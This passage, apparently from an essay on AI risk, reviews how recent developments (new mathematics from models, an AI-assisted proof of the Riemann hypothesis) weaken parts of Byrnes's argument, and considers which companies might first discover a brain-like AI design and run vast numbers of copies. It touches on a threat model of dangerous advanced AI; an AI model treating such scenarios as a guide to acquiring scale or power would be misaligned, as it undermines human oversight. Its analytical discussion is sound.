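Events since 2025 have weakened part of Byrnes's argument. He suggested that imitating human writing naturally limits language models to existing human knowledge, but models have since produced new mathematics. He also cited the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers, as something people had failed to solve despite a large reward, and AI helped to prove it in November 2026. Byrnes had expected language models to remain ordinary research tools in the search for a new design, comparable to a programming library. If they can do more than that, the companies that run the most copies have a good chance of finding the design first, and several companies could be searching at once.

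Byrnes had considered that possibility and did not think it would change the danger that follows the discovery. It does change who is likely to lead, because a large company that made the discovery could run a huge number of brain-like AIs at once on chips it already owned.
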